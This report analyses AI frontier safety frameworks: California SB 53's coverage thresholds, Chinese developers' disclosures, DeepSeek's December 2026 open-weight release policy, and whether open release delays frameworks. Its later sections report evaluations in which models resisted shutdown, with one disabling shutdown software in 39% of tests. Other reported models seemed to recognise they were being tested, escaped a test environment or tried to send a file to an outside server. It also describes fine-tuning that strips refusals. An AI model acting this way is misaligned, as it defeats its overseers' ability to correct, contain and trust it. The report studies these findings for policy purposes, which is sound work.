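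### The case against them

The Center for Data Innovation argues that the threshold of 10^26 operations has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose it for an executive order in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The Center cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It objects that a rule meant for a handful of systems will cover hundreds, many of them no longer exceptional, while missing dangerous models trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

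The number of companies required to publish a framework should grow much more slowly than the projected number of models, because each developer needs only one framework for all its models. If ten large developers each release 20 models above the threshold, there will be 200 models but only ten required frameworks. Developers below the revenue threshold don't need one.

Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports a concern that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff" and give companies a reason to stay just below them. This incentive is probably weak under SB 53. A company with $490 million in revenue is unlikely to turn down $20 million in sales to avoid publishing a framework, and one that cut a training run short might fall behind its competitors. The incentive would grow if California added expensive duties at the same thresholds.

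The revenue test is harder to defend for a company that grows quickly. Suppose a start-up trains a model using more than 10^26 operations in 2026, earns $40 million that year and earns $3 billion in 2027. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the start-up doesn't become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028. By then, millions of people might have used its model for a year. Revenue is a reasonable measure of what a company can afford but a poor measure of what its model can do. Investors may also have given the company enough money to pay for safety work long before it has many customers.

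### Proposals to change who is covered

Several proposals would cover companies with large budgets and small revenues. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, based on a policy framework it published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A company that had raised $2 billion could still not be covered if it spent the money over more than two years.

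In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a blueprint that would use training spending to help determine which developers the law covers. Its example is an invented start-up, Unicorn AI, which leaves Google DeepMind, raises a large sum and plans a training run at about four times the legal compute threshold. Unicorn AI spent well over $100 million on training the year before, so its engineers and lawyers can tell without asking a regulator that the law covers it. Under SB 53, the same company would owe only the duties of a smaller frontier developer until its revenue passed $500 million. Anthropic's test would also exempt it if its research budget stayed below $1 billion.

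A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper proposed regulating large developers as companies instead of relying on triggers for individual models, because those triggers go out of date. This would deal well with a company that has several dangerous systems, all below the compute threshold. But legislators would still have to decide which companies to include, and a test based on size could miss the small, well-funded laboratories that SB 53 already leaves out.

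The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would fit the laws' purpose better than one based on compute. Its main drawback is that a developer can't be sure what a model can do until it has at least partly trained and tested it, and some of a framework's protections need to be in place before then.

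The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (late 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument for letting companies write their own frameworks, but changes in AI can also make a fixed compute threshold outdated. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Scott Singer and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

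Governor Newsom released recommendations on 18 November for the state to set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Taken literally, these standards would have no size tests and would apply even to a two-person start-up. The recommendations aren't law, and legislators would probably keep some exemption.

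By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law. It has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. A compute threshold is simple and gives developers advance notice, but it is hard for outsiders to check because most leading developers don't publish the figures. Revenue is easy to check for a listed company and much harder for a private start-up. The department can only make recommendations, so a company below the thresholds will stay there until the legislature changes them or the company grows past them.

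## Chinese developers, from general pledges to DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

Zhipu AI promised in May 2024 to publish a framework. DeepSeek, which had made no such promise, published one thirty months later and is the first Chinese developer known to have done so. In between, Chinese companies signed a domestic safety pledge, ran private tests and, in the autumn of 2026, reduced the hacking abilities of several new models, but they rarely told the public which risks they would refuse to take.

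### A promise abroad and a pledge at home

Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 28 January 2025) argued that the coming Paris summit was a chance for more Chinese companies to join. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February, but DeepSeek never did.

DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had already signed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), in December 2024. Singer found it very similar to the Seoul commitments. Under both, companies promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what their frontier models could and couldn't do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security.

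Singer's list of shared promises doesn't include publishing a framework by a set date. As with the White House commitments of 2023, a company could keep them all without saying what test result would make it hold back a release. An analyst measuring how long companies took to publish a framework after signing therefore shouldn't count from the domestic pledge, but should record it separately. At least seventeen Chinese companies were willing to sign a text about frontier risks, but only three promised a framework. It is unclear how many of the others Britain and South Korea invited to do so.

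There is still no evidence from 2026 that the Seoul commitments led Chinese developers to publish frameworks. Of the ten developers discussed here, only DeepSeek is known to have published one, and it is among the seven that didn't sign. One publication is far too little to show that signing discouraged anyone from publishing.

### Why so little reached the public

The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks, and added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce the findings of such tests. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, noted that the scope and timing of DeepSeek's tests were still unknown and that attempts to get a comment from the company had failed.

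Experts cited by Digitimes blamed the political climate. They said Beijing was watching closely for threats from AI, so companies kept quiet about risks to avoid damaging market confidence. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk reports partly because the reports help them raise money, according to Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore.

This is a plausible reason for hiding test results but a weaker one for not publishing a framework, because a framework can set out rules without revealing that any model has failed a test. Still, if a company publicly lists loss of control as a risk, people may ask whether its models have shown signs of it. The explanation comes from outside observers, and no company has confirmed it.

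SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of 857 models that Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The review covered Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models, which leaves 13 with some safety disclosure but no result that it could tie to the model.

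Only nine of the 31 results were available at or before launch. The other 22 came too late to help anyone deciding on launch day whether to adopt the model. If the developer also released the weights at launch, those results came too late for it to keep the weights private.

SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies, so its percentages aren't evidence that American developers disclose more. It also counted 857 releases from nine companies, or about 95 each, which suggests that many were variants of the same model. If a company released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest, it would score 10%, even though it had tested the version most likely to be dangerous. The review also starts in 2021, when most models were too weak to need such tests. A rate for each company's strongest models since 2025 would better measure current practice.

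### The Shanghai framework

Before DeepSeek released its policy, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing and Singapore.

The laboratory's framework shouldn't count as a publication event for any of the companies, because the limits it recommends to the industry don't bind Alibaba or Tencent until they adopt them. The laboratory also builds models, so it could have its own entry in the event history if it committed to applying the framework to them. That entry would still be unusual, since a state-backed institute has less to lose than a company from describing dangers in public.

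The framework may have had some influence on DeepSeek. According to an AI-generated article on Sina's finance site, DeepSeek's policy drew on version 2.0, but no better source has confirmed this. If it did, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI gave a company with no framework a text to start from, a role similar to METR's in the United States.

### What the other developers have disclosed

Several of DeepSeek's rivals took action on safety in the second half of 2026 without publishing a framework.

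| Developer | Seoul signatory | Known safety measures and disclosures | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes, May 2024 | Security review of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights; outside risk assessment | None found in June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yes, by February 2025 | None identified | None in December 2025 |
| 01.AI | Yes, by February 2025 | None identified | None in December 2025 |
| Alibaba | No | Safety principles; weaker offensive cyber skills in recent models | None found in June 2026 |
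| Tencent | No | Framework for data, algorithms and operations; weaker cyber skills in Hy4; outside risk assessment | None known |
| Moonshot | No | Weaker offensive cyber skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro | None known |
| ByteDance, Baidu, StepFun | No | None identified | Unknown |

Tencent is the only one of these companies with something called a safety framework. Mint describes the document as covering data, algorithms and operations. The description doesn't mention severe risks or a level of risk that Tencent wouldn't accept, so on that basis the document doesn't count as a frontier safety framework.

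Ding and Anderson report most of the other measures in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Z.ai warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot announced curbs on the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro when it introduced the model on 24 October, but still planned to publish its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

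Such measures may well do more for safety than a document would. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese testing organisation Fangcun AI, thinks removing material on offensive hacking from a model's training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness. But each measure applies to one model. Moonshot hasn't said publicly how good at hacking a model must be before it removes the skill, so outsiders can't predict what it will do with the next one. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned in November that models would reach "a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", but Tencent isn't known to have published where it thinks that threshold lies.

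Alibaba went furthest in one respect by unveiling the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, so users can't download the full model. Ding and Anderson describe this alongside the safety measures, but companies also have a commercial reason to withhold the weights of their best models. If Alibaba had published a framework with a rule on releasing weights, outsiders could check whether its decision followed from the rule.

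The evidence in the table's last column is weakest for ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun, because neither METR's index nor the Future of Life Institute's covers them. An analyst should record their status as unknown until somebody has searched their Chinese-language sites. The same goes for Tencent and Moonshot, though they have had more press attention, and coverage of their cyber measures would probably have mentioned a published framework.

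### How DeepSeek's policy works

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes DeepSeek's policy summary as a 12-page document setting out the company's internal framework for assessing and managing systemic risks. It covers both ways DeepSeek releases models, publishing the weights and offering access through its website and API.

The policy addresses cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well the safeguards work. It tests behavior separately from ability because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so, and DeepSeek treats the ability and the tendency as different risks.

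DeepSeek then compares the model with reference models from across the industry and gives it a level in each area:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek analyses the model against its red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release and gets approval from its ethics committee |
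| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek withholds the weights unless the analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and the company records this internally. The committee must also approve |

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead with the release. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

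A model has a separate level for each risk, so low levels in some areas don't offset a high level in another. If a model is at L1 for manipulation and biology but at L3 for cyberattacks, the L3 condition should apply to all the weights, since DeepSeek can't publish only the harmless parts of a model.

DeepSeek also tests models without the filters that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. Yicai's Chinese-language report says DeepSeek does this for every model it intends to release openly. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, mentions the test only as a condition for L2. Yicai's version makes more sense, since DeepSeek needs to know what an unprotected model can do before it can confidently place the model at L1.

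The weakest part of the scheme is that its levels depend on how other models score. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking and the best model of any kind scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is at L2, so it needs the red-line analysis and the committee's approval. A month later, before DeepSeek has released anything, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 70. DeepSeek's model is now at L1, although it is as good at hacking as before.

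The argument for this is reasonable, since withholding a model that scores 65 protects very few people if attackers can already download one that scores 70. But the rule makes DeepSeek's L1 limit depend on the strongest model that any developer makes available for download, including developers with no framework at all. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks have a similar weakness. The policy still requires a safety assessment at L1, so the protection it provides there depends largely on how strict that assessment is.

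The L3 condition is stricter, but outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek meets it, because the company keeps its record of the safety margin private and the published accounts give no figure for the margin required. The ethics committee that oversees the policy must have at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global reports that they come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts may join when necessary, though the published accounts mention no reserved seats for them. Most of the people deciding whether to release a model will therefore have jobs that depend on releases.

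DeepSeek says it will publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. This promise is easy to check. If the cards include safety results, DeepSeek's share in a future count like SemiAnalysis's should rise sharply.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek had begun to be more transparent shortly before it published the policy. It commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate the August version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia published the results on 25 November according to 程, but on the last weekend of the month according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026). Concordia says DeepSeek promised not to review, change or veto the findings.

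Concordia found that the August version was substantially safer than the April one. The August model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, though it resisted being shut down in some cases. Concordia also warned that the improvements relied on protections that a skilled attacker could get around. This weakness matters a lot for a company that publishes its models' weights, and it supports DeepSeek's decision to test models without the server-side filters.

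Fangcun AI tested a different model, V4.1 Flash, without DeepSeek's money or help. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that when Fangcun warned the model of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model was equally capable in both conditions, so the difference shows why DeepSeek wants to measure tendencies separately from capabilities.

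Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Hoje Macau reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found the same ability in several leading Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek's. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, it will get a low score for dangerous tendencies, and DeepSeek's analysis could overstate the safety margin.

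### Recording the policy as an event

The coding sheet has a clear entry for almost every field:

| Field | Entry for DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| First publication | 3 December 2026 |
| Evidence for the date | Press reports from the same day |
| Type of document | Summary of an internal policy |
| Reason for publication | Voluntary, as far as is known |
| Signing date | None (domestic pledge in December 2024, recorded separately) |
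| Comparable model | R1, January 2025 |
| Filing with a regulator | None known |
| Final status | Published |

R1 is a sensible starting point for the third clock because Singer wrote at the time that it competed with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published its policy about 22 months after R1 and about 23 months after DeepSeek-V3, so starting from V3 instead would make little difference.

DeepSeek's earlier publications should not replace December 2026 as the date of its policy, because DeepSeek did not say in any of them what would stop it from releasing a model. *Model Mechanism and Training Methods* explained to users how the models worked, with the stated purpose of helping people use them effectively and reducing the risks of improper use. The company had also said that it ran safety assessments and attacked its own models during development, and it had advised users to limit what AI agents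 could do without approval.

The full policy may contain exceptions that the summary leaves out. But unlike the documents from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, the summary includes capability thresholds: DeepSeek's three levels, though these are relative. A rule strict enough to exclude those three companies could therefore still include DeepSeek.

The published accounts describe conditions for releasing a model. They don't mention conditions for halting its development or protection of unreleased weights against theft, so both parts are unconfirmed.

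### Why December 2026

DeepSeek says it published the policy because models have become much more capable and a growing body of research suggests they could cause systemic harm. Those reasons would have applied equally six months earlier, and the company hasn't named a law, incident or negotiation that prompted the policy, so any explanation of the timing is an inference.

European law seems to have had the clearest influence on the policy's wording. IT之家 quotes the policy as covering "systemic risks" that arise from models' "high-impact" dual-use capabilities. The EU AI Act uses nearly the same terms to define the models subject to its strictest rules. DeepSeek's four risk areas match those in the EU Code of Practice, except that DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy appeared four months after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers.

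But DeepSeek isn't a Code signatory, and the Code would have let it give a framework to the regulator without publishing one. DeepSeek may also have taken the wording from Chinese specialists who had read the European rules, rather than from the rules themselves. Its policy treats "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as synonyms, and Concordia's evaluation in November covered the same four areas plus a fifth. The resemblance is good evidence of where the ideas came from, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek published to satisfy the EU.

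**China's draft export controls** fit the timing better. On 16 October, 48 days before the policy appeared, the Ministry of Commerce proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies. Infobae reports that the plan would ban the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. It could also restrict the use abroad of models deemed "world-leading".

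This is a serious threat to a company that publishes its weights, because anyone abroad can download them as soon as they are released. DeepSeek's L3 covers models at or above the global frontier, the models a regulator would most likely call world-leading. The company may have hoped to show that it could hold back dangerous models itself, so that the state wouldn't need to restrict the rest.

The government had been sending mixed signals on openness. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about AI in the same speech. DeepSeek's policy fits both messages by restating the company's commitment to open weights and adding conditions for the most capable models.

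This explanation has two problems. The draft controls what companies may export, and no reported provision would reward them for publishing a policy. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot also faced the same draft, but they responded by changing their models.

**Domestic safety and ethics rules** probably shaped the policy's organisation. In May, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that it requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In early November, the country's main economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. A company that expected such guidelines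 had good reason to set up an ethics committee and give it a formal role.

These rules explain the committee better than publication. The Tribune describes a Chinese system of legal obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. A company can meet all of these requirements by working with officials and testers, without explaining its limits to the public. The system may even have discouraged voluntary frameworks, since a developer that already answers to the state has less need to write its own rules. A published limit could also become awkward if the state later set a different one.

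**Security incidents** gave DeepSeek a more direct reason to reassure people. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already broken out of its testing environment during a UK government test. According to Hoje Macau, the Chinese government warned in the weeks before DeepSeek's policy appeared that advanced models were showing "signs of escaping human control" and that this could threaten humanity's survival.

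The government's warning may have mattered more than the incidents. If Chinese companies had kept quiet about severe risks to avoid alarming the government and the markets, speaking up would have become less risky once the government was raising the alarm itself. This would help explain why DeepSeek could publish in 2026 what it had kept private in 2025, but not why other companies that heard the same warning aren't known to have done so.

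Announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic may have affected the exact date of DeepSeek's policy. 程 reports that both companies said on the Tuesday of that week that they were slowing down for safety reasons. DeepSeek could have brought forward a document that was nearly ready, though it could hardly have written twelve pages and set up a committee in two days.

Talks between the United States and China are the least convincing explanation for DeepSeek's policy. Before a summit in Shenzhen that autumn, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods for evaluating advanced models. Neither government mentioned this in its statement afterwards. DeepSeek may have wanted to look responsible while the subject was on the agenda, but nothing links the policy to the talks.

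DeepSeek may also have meant the policy for investors. On 19 November, Yicai ran a headline asking whether the company had completed a funding round of about 100 billion, presumably in yuan, and mentioning 31 backers. If American companies publish risk reports partly to raise money, as Sun suggested, DeepSeek may have started to do the same, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

Pressure from inside China is the best-supported explanation for the timing, because four of DeepSeek's rivals also took visible steps on cyber risk between August and November. DeepSeek's choice to publish is harder to explain, since those rivals had the same government and many of the same customers abroad. Concordia's evaluation suggests the decision wasn't sudden. DeepSeek must have commissioned it before late November, so it was willing to let outsiders publish unflattering findings about its models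 before it announced any rules of its own.

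## Whether open-weight release delays or prevents a framework

DeepSeek took about 22 months after R1 to publish a framework, and Alibaba and Mistral had published none when the Future of Life Institute last checked. All three became known for open-weight models. One explanation is that a framework costs such a developer more than it costs a company that runs its models only on its own servers. The argument has four steps:

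1. Many of the safeguards in a framework, such as filters, account bans and monitoring, work only while the developer runs the model.
2. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't recall them.
3. If a model turns out to be dangerous, an open-weight developer therefore has to withhold it, while a closed developer can add safeguards and sell it anyway. The same promise costs the open-weight developer more.
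4. Open-weight developers should therefore publish frameworks later than closed ones, or not at all.

Several open-weight developers have published frameworks, even though safeguards weaken once the weights are public. A company can word its framework so that its commitments are easy to keep.

### Which safeguards survive release

DeepSeek accepts the first part of the argument, since it tests models without its server-side filters before publishing their weights. But developers can also build protections into the model itself, by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Refusals are the weaker protection because removing them through fine-tuning takes less work than restoring missing knowledge. Xiaojian Li of Fangcun AI, who favours removing hacking material, told Ding and Anderson that no existing method eliminates the risk completely.

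Open release also saves a developer some money, which the argument leaves out. Much of the cost of a framework comes from protecting weights from theft, and a developer that releases its weights has to protect them only until it has tested the model and decided to publish. If all its models are safe to publish, its framework could cost less to carry out than a closed competitor's.

### How Meta's framework treats open release

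Meta was the most prominent open-weight developer to publish a framework by the Paris deadline. In the 2025 version, Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly, but labelled its high risk level "Do not release". Only a core research team could use a model at that level until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The Center for AI Policy called this a "refreshing concession" after Meta's long publicity campaign for open source.

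Meta limited the concession by counting a catastrophic outcome only if it was "net new", meaning that nobody could already bring it about with existing tools and resources. Those tools could include a rival's open-weight model, so Meta might not have had to hold back a model that only matched it.

Meta replaced this version on 7 April 2026 with a new text whose change log confirms that the first version dates from 3 February 2025. The old version already let a model move down a level once safeguards worked, so the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is less of a retreat than it sounds. Other changes made the framework stricter. Meta now judges whether an outcome is "net new" by what people could do without general-purpose AI, so it can no longer discount an outcome because a rival's model already makes it possible. However, its definition of an uplift study still gives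 the comparison group access to existing AI models, so the baseline is inconsistent.

The new version also ties a model's risk rating to the way Meta plans to release it. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category is at moderate risk or lower. For a release through its own apps, Meta tests the model with suitable tools. For an open release, it also fine-tunes the model to find out how capable an attacker could make it. The scores below are invented:

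| Planned release | Version that Meta tests | Highest score in any category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own apps | The model with tools | 70% | Moderate or lower, so Meta may deploy it |
| Open weights | The same model after fine-tuning for hacking | 80% | Provisionally high, so Meta may not publish the weights before harder tests |

Meta could put this model in its apps at once while holding back the weights. If the harder tests confirmed the high rating, Meta would have few ways to make an open release safe enough. In biology, for example, its illustrative minimum for release is 80% refusals on a test of dangerous questions and 40% under typical attacks. A closed model can keep meeting that standard, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the refusals away. Meta says it takes such attackers into account when it considers open release.

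### What OpenAI did before releasing its open-weight models

OpenAI had sold closed models under a framework for 20 months when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that the models needed more safety tests.

For an open-weight model, OpenAI couldn't rely on monitoring or bans to meet the conditions its *Preparedness Framework* sets for models at the High level, so it tested the worst version it thought an attacker could make. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the larger model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges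 in a coding environment.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that the company wanted to answer:

- **Could an attacker fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?** OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that its own attempt had not got there. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas.
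- **Would the release significantly advance what open models could do in biology?** OpenAI found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might increase biological capabilities marginally.

As an outside reviewer, METR (2025) examined whether the fine-tuning method was sound, but it didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

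The answer to the first question is only as reliable as OpenAI's rating of o3. It also describes what OpenAI's staff could achieve in 2025, but the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods. The second question compares the model with other current open models, not with the fixed 2021 baseline that OpenAI uses to define High, so a series of small increases could go unnoticed. OpenAI needed the first question to guard against this.

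OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows that a developer can have a framework with real limits and still publish weights, though with some testing and delay. But OpenAI would have lost little by withholding gpt-oss after a bad test result, because it was a secondary product and OpenAI was already selling a stronger model.

### What a promise to withhold weights costs

Suppose two companies each find that a new model has crossed a danger threshold. The closed developer spends two months building filters and then sells the model as planned. The open-weight developer can build the same filters and offer the model through its own service, but it loses the downloads that made the company popular. That loss is small for a company with a large cloud business and severe for one whose reputation depends on open releases.

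Publishing a framework may also hurt an open-weight developer politically. If it publishes a rule for withholding dangerous weights, it concedes that some models are too dangerous to release openly, and supporters of legal limits on open models can quote that concession.

The promise was easy to make when open models were far behind the best closed ones, because no open model was likely to reach the limit soon. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By that reasoning, open-weight developers should have been less willing to publish a framework in late 2026 than in early 2025, but DeepSeek became more willing.

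DeepSeek limited the burden of a framework by tying its release levels to rivals' models. Nvidia avoided most of that burden by setting no capability thresholds. Releasing open weights therefore gives a company a reason to write a weaker framework, but it doesn't explain why a company would write none.

### Release strategy and publication compared

The table below covers the Seoul signatories except IBM and Samsung, plus DeepSeek and Alibaba, for a total of twenty developers. It classifies each by how it released the models it was best known for when it published its framework. Signatories without a framework are classified as of the Paris deadline, and Alibaba as of June 2026. Publication status is the latest known, but some checks date from December 2025.

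| Main release strategy | Published a framework | No framework found | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly open | Meta, G42, Nvidia, DeepSeek | Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax, Alibaba | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Mixed | Cohere, Microsoft | Zhipu AI, 01.AI | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Mainly closed | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Amazon, xAI | Inflection | 7 of 8 (88%) |

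The difference is in the direction the argument predicts, but it could be due to chance. If release strategy had no effect, a gap at least this large between the open and closed groups would still appear about one time in seven.

Classifying developers as open or closed also requires judgement. Cohere let researchers download its Command R models but charged businesses to use them, and Microsoft published its small Phi models while selling OpenAI's closed ones. Zhipu and 01.AI published some models and kept others closed. Counting Cohere and Microsoft as open, and Zhipu and 01.AI as closed, narrows the gap between open and closed developers to 60% against 70%. The opposite choice widens it to 40% against 90%.

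The evidence that open-weight release delays a framework is stronger than the evidence that it prevents one. Five of the seven closed developers that published a framework did so before February 2025, while no mainly open developer had one by then. Among the signatories, two of the six open developers met the Paris deadline, compared with probably six or seven of the eight closed ones, depending on whether xAI's draft counts.

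Four companies have published both model weights and a framework, contrary to the pattern. Meta and G42 are the strongest counterexamples because both met the deadline and set capability thresholds. Nvidia is a weaker one because its framework hardly restricts what the company can release.

Inflection is the only closed developer in the table without a framework, and it may have stopped building frontier models. If so, every closed developer in the table that was still building them published a framework. ByteDance could be an exception, since it has mostly kept its leading models closed and nobody has established whether it has a framework.

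### Companies that changed their release strategy

Causation might also run the other way, with a company first deciding to keep its weights closed for commercial reasons and then finding that a framework adds little burden. The frameworks of closed developers would then follow from a choice that had nothing to do with safety.

Meta doesn't fit that order. It published its framework in February 2025, when it was still releasing its best models openly, and moved its leading Muse models to closed release only in 2026, at least eleven months later. Meta could have planned the change privately, but on the day it published the framework it was still arguing that "Open sourcing AI is not optional". It cited its Seoul commitment, not a new release strategy, as the background to the framework.

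Meta's move to closed models fits its 2026 revision better. "Deploy with mitigations" is a more useful rule for a company that runs its own models, because most of the mitigations work only on models the company runs itself. The revised framework also separates "closed release" from "open release" and requires an updated risk report when a model moves from closed to open. But Meta hasn't said that its release strategy led to the new wording, and it may have been responding to new laws.

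Alibaba is the more promising test because it restricted its weights before publishing any framework. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. The change may have been more gradual, since Alibaba also hadn't released the weights of Qwen3.8 when it previewed that model in July (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*).

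Alibaba has not given up open release either. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports that smaller Qwen4 models will have open weights. Alibaba is moving towards the arrangement OpenAI adopted in 2025, with a closed flagship and weaker open models.

Safety was probably only part of the reason Alibaba did not release Qwen4-Max's weights. It charges developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and it could not charge as much if competitors could host the same model. But Alibaba also took steps that protecting revenue alone would not have required: it removed training data meant to improve hacking skills, kept data for defensive work, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

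If closing the weights makes a framework easier to adopt, Alibaba should be among the next Chinese developers to publish one. No Alibaba framework has come to light, but only a few weeks have passed. DeepSeek has already weakened the prediction, because it published first and remains committed to open weights.

### The open-weight developers' own case

One argument open-weight developers make for releasing models that others consider risky is that outsiders can scrutinize them, and good evidence supports it. Meta says that independent assessments of its open models help it anticipate risks. According to Stan, Cohere reported in October 2026 that Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Cohere competes with Alibaba and had a reason to look for faults, but because the weights were public, other researchers could run the model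 and check the claim. However, outsiders find such problems after release, so copies of the faulty model stay in circulation even if the developer fixes the next one.

DeepSeek argues that openness strengthens society's defences, according to Yicai. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, which matters to organisations that can't send sensitive code to an outside company, but attackers get the same model. Under its 2026 framework, Meta can instead consider giving defenders, such as major software providers, special access to models with strong hacking skills. That only works if Meta withholds the weights from everyone else.

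According to the **marginal risk** argument, which also underlies DeepSeek's release levels, a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to what people can already do. The argument is persuasive for a single release, but without a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with 2021, the most permissive developer sets the limit for all the others.

These are all reasons to set a high threshold for withholding weights, but they don't justify keeping that threshold private. A company that believes them could publish and defend its threshold, as Meta did in 2025, so they are a poor defence of having no framework.

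### Separating release strategy from nationality

Of the seven developers in the table without a framework, four are Chinese. All five Chinese developers in the table have released the weights of at least some of their models, so the table can't show whether Chinese companies published frameworks late or not at all because their models were open or because the companies were Chinese. Outside China, three of the five mainly open developers have published a framework.

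The two explanations also overlap. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concludes that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models, though it wasn't the only cause. If the Chinese state encouraged companies to open their models and discouraged them from discussing severe risks in public, open weights and missing frameworks would appear together even if neither caused the other.

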